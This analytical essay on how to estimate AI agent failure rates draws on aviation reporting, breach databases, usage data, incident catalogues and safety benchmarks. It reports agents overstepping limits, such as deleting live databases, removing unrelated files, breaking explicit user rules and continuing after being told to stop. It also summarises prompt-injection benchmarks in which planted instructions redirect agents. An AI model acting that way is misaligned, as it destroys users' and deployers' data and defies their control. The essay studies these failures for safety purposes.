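Aviation has the same problem. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report unsafe situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. NASA runs it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for it. The FAA gives people who report within 10 days limited immunity from enforcement, and NASA may not reveal their identities to the FAA.

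These rules raise the chance that a noticed problem becomes a report, but they can't make that chance equal for everyone. The FAA's reasons for under-reporting include lack of awareness of the system, differences in motivation between parts of the industry, and judgements about whether an event was serious enough to report. Some people may also report mainly to reduce their own blame.

The reports may also be inaccurate. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify them. The FAA gives the example of clear-air turbulence, where even senior pilots' estimates of how far the aircraft dropped often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurement.

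The database also includes only some of the reports, less than 20% of those submitted, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, so the database contains almost no crashes and isn't a sample of everything that goes wrong in aviation. The FAA advises against using ASRS data for distributions or trends in general, but considers the data very effective for identifying hazards that deserve further study.

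Aviation's rates come from sources other than counts of reports. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that analysts divide accidents or deaths by aircraft departures, passenger departures or flight hours. Airlines also analyse data from flight recorders. These data can cover every flight on a properly equipped aircraft, whether or not anyone noticed a problem, but they do not show what the pilot intended.

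An agent's logs could serve the same purpose as flight recorder data but would have the same weakness. A log can show every command an agent ran, but a command to delete a database looks the same whether the user wanted it or not. Counting mistakes would also require a record of the task and what the user had approved.

Surveys can also be used to estimate rates, but NASA's survey of pilots shows how they can go wrong. From April 2001 to December 2004, interviewers telephoned pilots and asked how much they had flown and how often they had experienced certain events. The sample over-represented wide-body aircraft, and some questions asked for information that pilots could have had only by analysing the flight afterwards. Many answers were implausibly large. The National Academies point out that a few such answers can completely distort the estimated rate of a rare event. The National Research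 Council recommended against using the public data for rates or trends.

A survey asking companies how often their agents had destroyed data could have the same problem. Most companies would answer zero, so a handful of careless answers could determine the result. Few respondents would also know how many runs their agents had completed.

The National Research Council also noted that nobody had shown that changes in the rate of minor aviation incidents predicted changes in the rate of fatal accidents, although analysts had hoped to use the incidents as an early warning. A rise in the flaws and near misses reported in the agent catalogues might likewise be weak evidence that serious harm is becoming more common.

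### How a breach database corrects for its own choices

The telecoms company Verizon runs the VERIS Community Database (VCDB), a public collection of security incidents. Verizon launched it with more than 1,200 incidents drawn from filings with the US health department, breach notices from state attorneys general, media reports and press releases. Disclosure rules therefore shaped the collection from the start, because a hospital that must notify the government of a breach is more likely to appear in it than a company with no such duty.

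Verizon picks most VCDB cases at random, with a preference for recent ones, and deliberately adds healthcare cases and some priority incidents. It tags the deliberate additions and publishes the make-up of each year's full list of candidates, so users can adjust for how cases were selected, though not for breaches that never became public.

The list for 2016, as it stood in January 2018, had 1,996 cases, of which 516 were tagged healthcare and 75 were tagged priority. If staff had processed all the tagged cases but only half of the other 1,405, healthcare would have made up 40% of the processed cases, compared with 26% of the full list. Counting each processed untagged case twice would restore the 26% share.

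This correction works because Verizon knows how it chose the cases. No one knows how likely an agent's failure is to be publicly reported, so the catalogues of agent failures can't use similar weights. They can label how each event came to light, as Kumar and colleagues do, so that users can at least separate researchers' demonstrations from harm. Verizon's annual breach report combines data from many contributors, and Verizon doesn't claim that the findings represent all breaches and tells readers that "bias exists".

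### What denominators exist for agents

Companies that sell access to models can see activity that never becomes a report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which other businesses use to build agents on Claude. Claude classified the calls. It labeled 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It labeled 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% as having a human involved in some way.

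The 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, measures how often agents take actions they can't undo, not how often they fail. An email to a customer can't be unsent, for example, but most such emails are presumably intended. Reversible actions can also cause harm, such as when an agent overwrites a file and the user finds out only after the last backup has expired.

The figure can't be converted to a rate per run either, because Anthropic had no reliable way to group API calls into sessions. If every session had 100 calls, the average session would include 0.8 irreversible calls, but anywhere from 0.8% to 80% of sessions could include at least one, depending on how tightly those calls clustered.

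The classifications are uncertain too. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. They could not tell whether an agent's financial trades were real, and they believe that many apparent data thefts were evaluations. A single call may also not show whether an action is reversible. The PocketOS deletion, for example, looked permanent at first.

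Combining this sample with the incident catalogues does not give reliable failure rates, because the calls come from one company's models and the incidents from many companies' products. Software work also takes many calls per task, so a sample of calls over-represents it, as Anthropic acknowledges. Software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of the tool calls, while coding agents account for 67 of Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents, or 34%. Dividing one share by the other would make coding agents look safer than average, but a comparison by task could give the opposite result.

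Reports can also increase because more people are using agents. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 47 failure labels in June 2025 and 100 in July, but use can grow nearly that fast. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If reports of deleted files had also doubled over those weeks, the number of reports per user would not have changed.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, and its data include one rate that bears on failures, which is how often users interrupt the agent. Users with around 10 sessions' experience did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. That category includes cases where the agent went wrong and cases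 where the user had forgotten to mention something, so it is at best a rough guide to mistakes, and it doesn't show how many did damage.

The same data suggests that the chance of noticing a failure changes with the user's experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users check fewer actions in advance but step in more often while Claude Code is working. It is unclear whether they catch more or fewer failures overall.

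A later analysis by Anthropic draws on a sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but the sample size doesn't show how many sessions took place in total. The analysis also puts average use at 20 hours a week per user, a measure similar to flight hours in aviation. Calculating total hours of use would also require the number of users, and calculating a failure rate would require a count of failures from the same sessions.

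The replications could supply part of that rate. An agent's rate of harm from a given hazard is the chance that it meets the hazard, multiplied by the chance that it then causes harm. For example, if an agent met a hazard in one run in 10,000 and caused harm in a quarter of those runs, it would cause harm in one run in 40,000. The one in 10,000 is invented, and developers' logs would have to provide the real figure. The quarter is about the average for the five models in the main runs, but it would also need adjusting, because the replications used hazards that had already led an agent to cause harm.

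### Which claims survive

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure occurs. Grigorev's postmortem, for example, shows that an agent can destroy a live system while trying to remove duplicates. Counts of verified incidents also give a minimum for the number of people and organisations harmed. Even if a few of the reports are wrong, agents have harmed at least dozens with no attacker involved.

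Claims about gaps in testing also hold even if the counts are not frequencies. If every case in a test suite begins with an attacker's planted instruction, the suite omits accidental deletions, however common or rare they are. Kumar and colleagues use their Registry for this kind of comparison, and add that the number of records on a failure does not determine how much priority a benchmark should give it.

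Report counts alone cannot show that one failure is three times as common as another. Thirty reports of one and ten of the other would support that claim only if both failures were equally likely to be reported publicly. If the first were three times as likely to be reported, the two would be equally common. Small differences in rank are even weaker evidence of which failure is more common.

Wang and colleagues' finding that 62 of 72 harmful incidents had no attacker falls between these cases. For attacks to be as common as accidents, they would have to be about six times less likely to be reported, and whether that is plausible depends on the harm. When files or databases disappear, the victim usually notices whether or not an attacker was responsible, and security companies have every reason to publicise attacks, so accidents probably do destroy data more often than attacks do. But when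 passwords or other data are copied, nothing goes missing. Such attacks could easily be six times less likely to come to light, so the catalogues are a poor guide to which kind of failure is more common for this harm.

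## What does agent safety research study?

Established benchmarks for AI agents focus heavily on attackers, but AI safety research as a whole does not. Its largest topic is interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Tests of accidental harm were rare for years, but researchers released several between April and November 2026. These findings come from counts of papers and test cases, which depend on search terms and definitions as much as counts of incidents do.

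### 185 papers beside 547 incidents

Al Hasan and Biswas made the most direct comparison of research with failures, using 185 research papers and the 547 safety failures they had confirmed on GitHub. To find the papers, they started with 68,816 published between January 2020 and December 2025 at 22 leading venues in software engineering, security, machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They kept those with a safety keyword and a coding-related word in the title or abstract, then used votes from three language models to select papers that mainly studied code generation. They read the remaining 462 papers, kept 148 that described a clear failure mode, and found another 37 by following citations to and from those 148.

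| Failure | GitHub issues | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint or instruction violation | 221 | 2 |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 0 |
| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 0 |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 1 |
| Deception | 86 | 0 |
| Secrets leakage | 44 | 13 |
| Insecure code | 41 | 0 |
| Offensive or biased code | 10 | 6 |
| Invented software packages | 1 | 6 |
| Copyright violation | 1 | 10 |

Only two papers study any of the three most common failures. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that researchers concentrated on the problems of older code-completion tools, such as training data leaking into the output, and missed the problems of agents that act. They overstate the contrast when they write that papers outnumber incidents for copyright, invented packages and memorised training data, because they count 12 incidents and 10 papers for memorisation.

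Timing explains part of the gap. The monthly incident counts start in June 2025, and researchers usually finish a conference paper months before it appears, so much of the literature predates the failures it supposedly leaves out. For example, researchers couldn't study how Claude Code deletes files until people were using it.

The search also left out relevant work. Papers had to mainly study code generation, so a benchmark for agents that send emails or move money would probably not qualify, even if every case in it concerned an accident. The table shows a zero for insecure code, although Al Hasan and Biswas cite at least three studies of security flaws in AI-generated code in their own related-work section. The other zeros could likewise mean that papers fell outside the search or received a different label.

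The incident column has gaps too. A programmer whose copyrighted code turns up in a stranger's project has little reason to file a bug report with the company that made the agent, so one copyright incident on GitHub is weak evidence of how often agents copy code. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that the two columns are "not directly comparable frequencies of the same phenomenon".

The difference between 134 and 0 still suggests that leading conferences published very little before 2026 about coding agents that destroy data during ordinary work. Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison also suggests that research on code models focused more on the code a model writes than on the commands an agent runs. The comparison doesn't show that researchers were preoccupied with attackers, because copyright violation, memorisation and invented packages can all happen without an attacker, and Al Hasan and Biswas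 excluded attacks from their incidents.

### What safety papers at the main conferences are about

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports a much larger count, which covers AI safety in general. It classified 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. It mainly examines how rarely safety research addresses racial harm, but its classification also shows what the field studies. A language model screened every title and abstract for candidates, and a second pass confirmed 2,182 as safety papers. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

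| Main topic | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check) | 113 | 5.2% |
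| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4.2% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| All other topics | 118 | 5.4% |

By topic count, safety research is not mostly about attackers. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together account for 549 papers, a quarter of the total, and interpretability alone has more. By a separate measure, 21.4% of safety papers involve designing an attack. Many red-teaming papers study chatbots that produce forbidden text, which has little to do with agents.

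In the same table, only 28 papers in total cover control (limiting what an untrusted model can do), scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. This suggests that safety researchers spend less of their time on catastrophe than is commonly thought.

Silva and Oduro also describe a shift from understanding models to "attacking and constraining" them. The relevant groups of topics grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. These groups include alignment training and safeguards, and only 549 of their 1,206 papers over the whole period are about red-teaming or adversarial robustness, so the 60% is not the share of research on attacks. The 2020 figure is based on just 34 papers, about six of which were in these groups.

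Only 0.8% of the safety papers, or about 17, draw on evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of papers on AI ethics. This is a more serious problem for anyone interested in everyday failures. Automated metrics appear in 93.8% of safety papers, but they only measure how a model behaves in tests someone has already thought of. They can't detect unexpected problems, such as a company's test suite being connected to its live database. The coding relied on titles and abstracts, so it may have missed papers that mention evidence from deployed systems only in the full text.

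The count doesn't measure how much research exists on accidents, because Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly. Their definition covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and they put the reliability of ordinary systems in a separate class. They could classify a paper on agents that edit the wrong file as reliability or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller had used a broader definition to classify papers from many of the same conferences. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's screening put 27.3% under safety and 63.1% under reliability or general machine learning.

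Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints, industry reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Those exclusions remove much of the work on agents. For example, InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, appeared in the Findings volume of a language-processing conference, and they excluded Findings papers. Their figures therefore describe the most prestigious part of safety research and miss many of the tests that developers run on agents.

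### Research and priorities outside those conferences

Safety researchers often publish on preprint servers and laboratory websites without going through a conference. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tried to include this work by adding preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. They compared these with 1,775 AI ethics papers and found that ethics researchers deal more with tangible harm, while safety researchers mostly anticipate risks from what AI systems can do.

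Not all of those anticipated risks involve an attacker. The concerns that appear almost exclusively in the safety papers include deliberate tampering with an agent's rewards by an attacker, but also unsafe exploration, in which an agent learns by trial and error and one of the trials does damage. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers on 9 July 2025, shortly before the Replit deletion, so their map can't show whether laboratories responded to the accidents that followed.

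Safety research focused even less on attackers before agents were common. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an earlier review by the same two researchers, covers 383 safety papers found by November 2023 and sorts them into eight types of risk. The largest group concerns noise and outliers, meaning data that is corrupted or unlike what the model was trained on. Adversarial attacks rank sixth. The search terms favoured this result, because "robust" was one of the three safety keywords and researchers very often use it to describe handling noisy data. Even so, the review is strong evidence that safety research has not always been about attackers. The field also studied unintended failures, though these were mostly errors such as misclassified images rather than agent failures such as deleted databases.

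AI companies state some of their priorities in safety frameworks, documents that commit them to extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks converge on three risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and loss of control. The first two mostly involve people misusing a model. Loss of control can happen without an attacker, but in these frameworks it refers to something far worse than an agent deleting a customer's bookings.

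Cohere's framework is an exception because it also covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use". That could include lost data, although Silva and Oduro's example is discrimination. They argue that the frameworks determine which tests get built and so which research gets funded and published. This is plausible, but their study doesn't test it. There are almost no papers on biological risk and dangerous capabilities, which counts against a simple version of the claim, at least for conference papers.

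A company's safety framework also doesn't cover everything the company studies. AI companies test whether their agents go beyond what they were allowed to do when nobody is attacking them, and Wang and colleagues took some of their incidents from the published results of these tests.

None of these surveys counts grants, so they can't show whether funders give a disproportionate share of their money to research on attacks. The number of papers on a topic doesn't measure its funding, because an expensive project and a cheap attack on a chatbot may each produce one paper.

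### Why benchmarks look more adversarial than the field

The benchmark *SEAM* (2026) sorts earlier agent benchmarks into three groups: those with a malicious user, those in which an outsider plants instructions, and those in which an innocent request leads to harm. Several of the best-known benchmarks belong to the first two groups. AgentHarm gives agents 110 malicious tasks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases in which an attacker plants instructions in tool results.

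Kumar and colleagues made the clearest comparison between one of these benchmarks, InjecAgent, and the incident record. InjecAgent pairs 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks, which gives 1,054 cases. In every case, the tool's response contains an attacker's instruction. InjecAgent therefore has no cases like the 92 failures in the Agent Incident Registry that no attacker triggered. Its tools also match only three of the Registry's 12 kinds of system: office assistants and browser agents, with 434 cases each, and coding agents, with 186.

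InjecAgent is meant to test prompt injection, so it reasonably leaves out accidents. But a good score does not show that an agent is safe in general. An agent could ignore all 1,054 planted instructions and still run a clean-up script on the wrong folder.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and finds a similar imbalance. It identifies an "external/adversarial evaluation bias", meaning that the benchmarks concentrate on threats from outside the agent. It describes six benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 as the beginning of a correction, because they test pressures that arise within the agent, which may lead it to break a rule it understands in order to finish a task. These tests are closer to what happened at Replit or PocketOS, but an agent may also mistake a live database for a test copy without being under any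 pressure.

The review also found that 34 of the 40 benchmarks use a sandbox and 26 give the agent a restricted set of tools. Researchers need a sandbox to test destructive commands safely, but the accidents often depended on details that a simplified environment omits, such as an old state file, a forgotten password or backups stored with the data they were supposed to protect. Twenty-four of the 40 report only a safety score, with no measure of useful work, so an agent could do well on them by refusing to do anything.

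Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure how much three benchmarks leave out: Agent-SafetyBench, AgentHarm and ToolSafety. Their method, SafeAudit, turns each benchmark into a list of rules:

1. A language model reads each test case and writes a rule that would have prevented the harm.
2. The researchers reduce these rules to a short list that still prevents all the harm in the benchmark's own cases.
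3. Another model invents new cases for the same tools, mostly with users who have good intentions or give ambiguous instructions. In one example, an agent transfers money to an out-of-date account number.
4. The agent attempts the new cases with the rules added to its instructions. Any case that still ends in harm counts as uncovered.

More than 20% of the new cases were not covered by the benchmarks. This is good evidence that an agent can pass the benchmarks and still cause harm in the same environment with the same tools. The exact percentage means less, because a language model invented the cases and nobody knows how often users encounter them. An agent might also ignore a rule that does apply, which would make a benchmark look less complete than it is. This is a real possibility because the main experiments used small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

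Benchmarks also differ in which victims they consider. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) argue that benchmarks concentrate on crimes against the public, such as harassment or weapons, and neglect damage to the company that deploys the agent. To illustrate this, they tested a safety filter that caught every harmful scenario in AgentHarm but only four of 27 prompt injection tasks in AgentDojo. They also ran a control experiment with a general-purpose language model as the filter, and its results suggest that harm to the deploying company isn't inherently harder to catch.

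Zhang and Jiang's paper supports more research on harm to deployers, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose. Their complaint overlaps with the complaint about accidents, because a company that loses its database is a deployer harmed by its own agent. But it also covers attacks: their main test uses prompt injection, and at least one of their examples, a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot through a planted calendar entry, needed an attacker.

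Safety tests that focus on attacks miss accidents, and ordinary coding benchmarks usually do too. SWE-bench, a standard test of whether agents can fix software, checks whether the final code works. Al Hasan and Biswas point out that such benchmarks rarely check whether the agent broke a rule, leaked a secret or damaged something else along the way. An agent that fixes the bug but deletes an unrelated folder can therefore get full marks.

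### Tests in which nobody attacks the agent

Some researchers tested agents without an attacker before the accidents of 2025 made news. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, used a language model to simulate tools and tested how agents handled incomplete instructions from users who meant no harm. It has 144 cases and 36 sets of tools. According to *AgentAuditor* (2025), the larger Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases in 349 environments, organised around eight kinds of risk and ten common ways in which agents fail.

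Newer benchmarks test failures closer to the incidents that users report. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study agents that do more than the user asked, for example by deleting unrelated files or an old backup of passwords during a harmless task. Their benchmark, Overeager-Gen, records an agent's actions by intercepting the commands it runs and by using the agent product's own event log. Before accepting a scenario, the researchers check that it can distinguish careful from overeager behaviour.

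The main experiment compares two versions of the user's request that differ only in whether they state what the agent may touch. Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated the limits, but it did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the request did not. Removing this statement raised the rate of overstepping by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model that Qu and colleagues compared this way.

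A benchmark that carefully explains the agent's permissions can make an agent look safe, but most users never write such an explanation. Qu and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that agents given an explanation stop working out the limits for themselves and simply match their actions to the text. But the agents may just be following clear instructions, as a user would want.

The sample is small enough to explain why the zero seems to conflict with the GitHub reports, where breaking an explicit rule was the most common failure. The published significance test implies that only about a dozen of 70 to 80 scenarios changed. With no failures in 70 to 80 runs, the true rate could still be around 4%. At that rate, an agent with millions of sessions would break many explicit rules. Real sessions can also last for hours, which gives the agent time to lose track of an instruction.

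*SNARE* (2026) extends this approach by adapting its tests to each agent, arguing that a fixed set of prompts is too easy for some agents and too hard for others. It builds harmless tasks from reusable parts, puts an avoidable trap in each task, and records whether the agent falls into the trap or adds or deletes files without being asked. It then runs each agent more often on the tasks that have caught it most often. *SNARE* tested four coding agents with five models each and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The highest rate for any combination of agent and model was 11.9 times the lowest.

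SNARE searches for scenarios that cause trouble and then repeats them, so its one-in-five average is higher than the average for a random selection of the same tasks and shouldn't be read as the chance that an agent will overstep during ordinary work. It also counts an unrequested file as overeager, even if the file does no harm. The comparison between products is more useful, although each product was tested on a somewhat different mix of scenarios.

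Deletion is prominent in some of these tests, as it is in the incident catalogues. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), 51.3% of the 150 test cases led coding agents to delete, wipe or cut off data, and 58.0% led them to act outside the intended target (a case can count under both). *VeriHarm-Bench* includes only the 150 highest-scoring cases from a larger pool, so these percentages partly reflect how the cases were selected. In one case, an agent gave every user on the machine full access to several files because the request said teammates should have no trouble opening them.

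Other benchmarks test whether an agent notices a danger the user has not mentioned. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduces OS-BLIND, in which every instruction is innocent and the harm becomes apparent only as the agent uses the computer. In *SEAM*, the agent has to combine two harmless facts from different screens, such as an allergy recorded in one place and an ingredient listed in another. The hazards in the database deletions were hidden in a similar way.

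*ACTBENCH* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) belongs with the tests of attacks, even though the tasks users request in it are harmless. It studies agents that complete benign tasks while doing something unauthorised. Each of its 300 harmless cases is paired with a version in which an attacker has planted text or altered the agent's memory or environment, and the researchers repeatedly revise the attack until it works. The attacks succeeded between 10.1% and 94.4% of the time, depending on the model. A survey that sorted benchmarks by the user's request alone would wrongly group *ACTBENCH* with studies of accidents.

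Most of these tests still use scenarios that researchers or language models made up. Wang and colleagues released their replications of reported incidents as a benchmark, and nearly half of the cases have no attacker. They estimate that running the whole benchmark on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so expense is no reason to leave accidents out. However, the cases come from public reports, so their mix has the same reporting bias.

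## Why might threat models lean towards attackers?

Timing and research practice probably explain the focus on attackers in AI agent benchmarks better than psychology does. Researchers could test how models respond to planted text before many agents were able to delete anything, and an attack is easier to define, report and publish than an accident. Computer security also supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Psychologists have good evidence that people overestimate how often vivid events happen, but the idea that this shaped research on agents is still conjecture.

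The lean towards attackers is clear in established agent benchmarks, but not in AI safety research as a whole. It may be partly justified, because a rare failure can be harmful enough to deserve attention.

### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the people chose first place for most of the letters, because words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. Offering payment for accuracy in a similar experiment made no difference.

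Another of their experiments is closer to how people learn about incidents. Participants heard a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Other participants tried to write down the names and remembered, on average, 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the less famous ones.

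A clever exploit against an office assistant is easier to recall than a wiped test folder, just as a famous name is easier to recall than an obscure one. A researcher who can recall five exploits and no wiped folders might conclude that exploits happen more often. Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that people judge how likely a one-off event is by imagining how it could come about, and that they consider only the simplest stories. An email that tells an agent to leak a password is a simple story, but the DataTalks.Club deletion depended on a chain of mix-ups that few people would have imagined in advance.

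The same paper also gives reasons for doubt. Common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, so a developer who sees agents overwrite files every week should think of that failure first. Tversky and Kahneman also proposed, but did not test, a "fallacy of initiative", in which people credit an opponent with less initiative and imagination than themselves. A security team that made this mistake would underestimate attackers.

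Availability would be a poor explanation if researchers knew accidents were more common and chose to study attacks anyway. A list of published papers doesn't show whether this happened.

### Dread

People see a risk as more serious when they dread it, however often they think it happens. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the research in 1987 and identified dread as one of the main qualities that make a hazard seem risky. People dread hazards that they see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal.

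The idea came from questionnaires. In one, experts, students, and members of the League of Women Voters and of a community club rated 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. The four groups gave similar ratings on these qualities, but the experts' judgements of overall risk followed estimates of yearly deaths much more closely than the other groups' did.

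People might dread an attacker more than a faulty clean-up script. But they also dread what they cannot control, such as an agent that keeps deleting emails after its user tells it to stop, so dread could draw attention to some accidents too. Dread might also matter less to AI researchers than to the public, if researchers judge risks as the experts in the survey did. If a survey found that researchers dread attacks no more than accidents, that would count against this explanation.

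### What studies of professionals have found

Both effects could occur in security work. *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (Tuma and Van Der Lee, 2022) describes teams of experts who look for threats by hand in brainstorming workshops. Brainstorming collects whatever comes to mind, so availability could easily influence it. There is little evidence about whether it does, and *Impact of Gender on the Evaluation of Security Decisions* (2023) notes that researchers had not yet systematically measured judgement bias in security decisions.

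In *Individual preferences in security risk decision making*, De Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2021) asked security professionals what they consider when they assess a risk. Of the 95 who gave usable answers, 87% named some kind of impact, only 43% named likelihood, and nobody named fear. When participants then ranked their top ten from a list of 28 considerations, only 34% included likelihood. De Wit and colleagues suggest that this may be "probability neglect", in which strong emotions lead people to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is.

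The survey is only weak evidence for that. Its list had 23 kinds of impact and a single item for likelihood, so the impact items could easily crowd likelihood out of the top ten. When participants rated each item separately, 92% called likelihood very or extremely important. Participants didn't mention fear, but people may not notice or admit that it affects them. Most importantly, the survey covered only malicious risks, so it cannot show whether professionals give attacks too much weight compared with accidents.

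*Perceptions of corporate cyber risks and insurance decision-making* (De Smidt and Botzen) surveyed 172 people who help make decisions about cyber risk, mostly at large companies in the Netherlands. Those who thought a successful attack was very likely had more often experienced one. That fits the availability heuristic, but a past attack is also evidence that a company is exposed. Many participants also seemed to underestimate what an attack would cost, so not all of their errors exaggerated the threat.

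*Kinetic and Cyber* (2015) describes a similar conflict among people who defend computer networks. Many are more afraid of vivid, recent risks, but they also tend to believe their own organisation is less exposed than others. Expertise doesn't seem to remove such biases. *Morshed* (2020), a study of security investment, cites research in which security professionals misjudged probabilities about as much as the general population. It also cites a review of 13 studies comparing students with professionals, nine of which found no difference in behaviour.

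*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning about their familiarity with safety research and their reactions to arguments about AI risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) used the questionnaire method from research on dread to study how academic AI experts and the public weigh AI's risks against its benefits. Neither was designed to find out whether agent researchers overestimate attacks. A simple test would ask those researchers to guess how many harmful attacks and how many accidents are in an incident catalogue, then list the incidents they remember. If availability affects their estimates, their guesses should match the incidents they remember more closely than the catalogue.

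### Threat modelling and hazard analysis

Computer security methods were developed to stop people who want to cause harm, while safety engineering methods come from fields such as aviation and chemical manufacturing, where most disasters begin with a fault or a mistake. A team's training can therefore affect which failures it finds, even if its members have no bias about how often each kind happens.

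Suppose a company uses an agent to delete old test files. The agent runs shell commands, reads the project's documentation to decide which files are old, and uses an account that can also access live customer files. A security team might analyse it with STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s and named after the initials of its six kinds of threat.

| STRIDE category | Question about the agent |
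|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone pose as the user and order a deletion? |
| Tampering | Could someone plant instructions in the documentation? |
| Repudiation | Could someone order a deletion and later deny it? |
| Information disclosure | Could someone make the agent reveal customer files? |
| Denial of service | Could someone make it delete files the company needs? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could someone use its account to reach files they may not open? |

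A safety team might use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. With older methods, analysts look for ways each component could fail. With STPA, they start from the losses to avoid, here the loss of customer files, and look for ways an action could lead to them even if every component works as designed. They consider four ways in which an action can be unsafe.

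| Unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The agent makes no backup before deleting files |
| Taken when it is dangerous | It deletes a folder that holds customer files |
| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | It deletes the originals before checking the copies |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps deleting after the user says stop |

The last two resemble what happened to the iCloud documents and to Summer Yue's mailbox. The team then asks why the agent might act this way. For example, a folder could have a misleading name, or the harness could have dropped the user's limits from a long conversation.

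The main practical difference is that every STRIDE question above begins with "could someone". A careful security analyst might still notice that the agent could delete customer files by mistake, but the checklist doesn't cover it. A safety team could make the opposite error by considering only innocent causes of a false belief and forgetting that somebody might have planted it. Both analyses could lead to the same fix of giving the agent an account that cannot access customer files.

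The survey by de Wit and colleagues suggests that checklists influence which risks professionals consider. Without prompting, 24% mentioned employees' health and safety, but 73% put it in their top ten after seeing it on a list. The open question and the ranking were different tasks, so the list may not explain the whole increase. Even so, a team with a checklist of attacks will probably find mostly attacks.

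Agent research has borrowed from computer security. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. "Red-teaming" and "threat model" also came to AI from security and military work. The shared vocabulary is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that researchers would have studied more accidents if they had trained in another field.

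AI safety as a whole also has other roots. Attacks were a minority topic in the earlier review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, where attacks and defences made up one of the four clusters of terms in the papers they reviewed. Another cluster concerned the safe control of agents in uncertain environments, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh connect to control theory and systems engineering. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise place their study of GitHub issues in a tradition of safety engineering that uses incident databases to find hidden hazards.

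This is strong evidence against the idea that AI safety simply inherited its outlook from security. A narrower claim about benchmarks for language-model agents could still be true, since most of those benchmarks are newer than the papers in that review. Researchers could test this directly by giving similar teams the same agent to analyse, assigning each team one of the two methods, and comparing the failures they miss.

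### What researchers gain from studying attacks

Attacks are easy to test. A researcher plants an instruction, checks whether the agent follows it, and reports the share of attempts that succeed. A comparison without the attack is also easy to run. For prompt injection, Wang and colleagues replaced the planted text with neutral text of the same length and reran the task.

An accident depends more on its surroundings than an attack does. Wang and colleagues had to run a real shell in isolated containers to reproduce accidental deletions, because a simulated shell would hide how commands interpret file paths. They also had to place the hazard in ordinary material, such as a configuration file or a long inbox, and avoid tool names that would reveal the test. An agent that sees a tool called "delete production database" may be more careful than it would be in real use.

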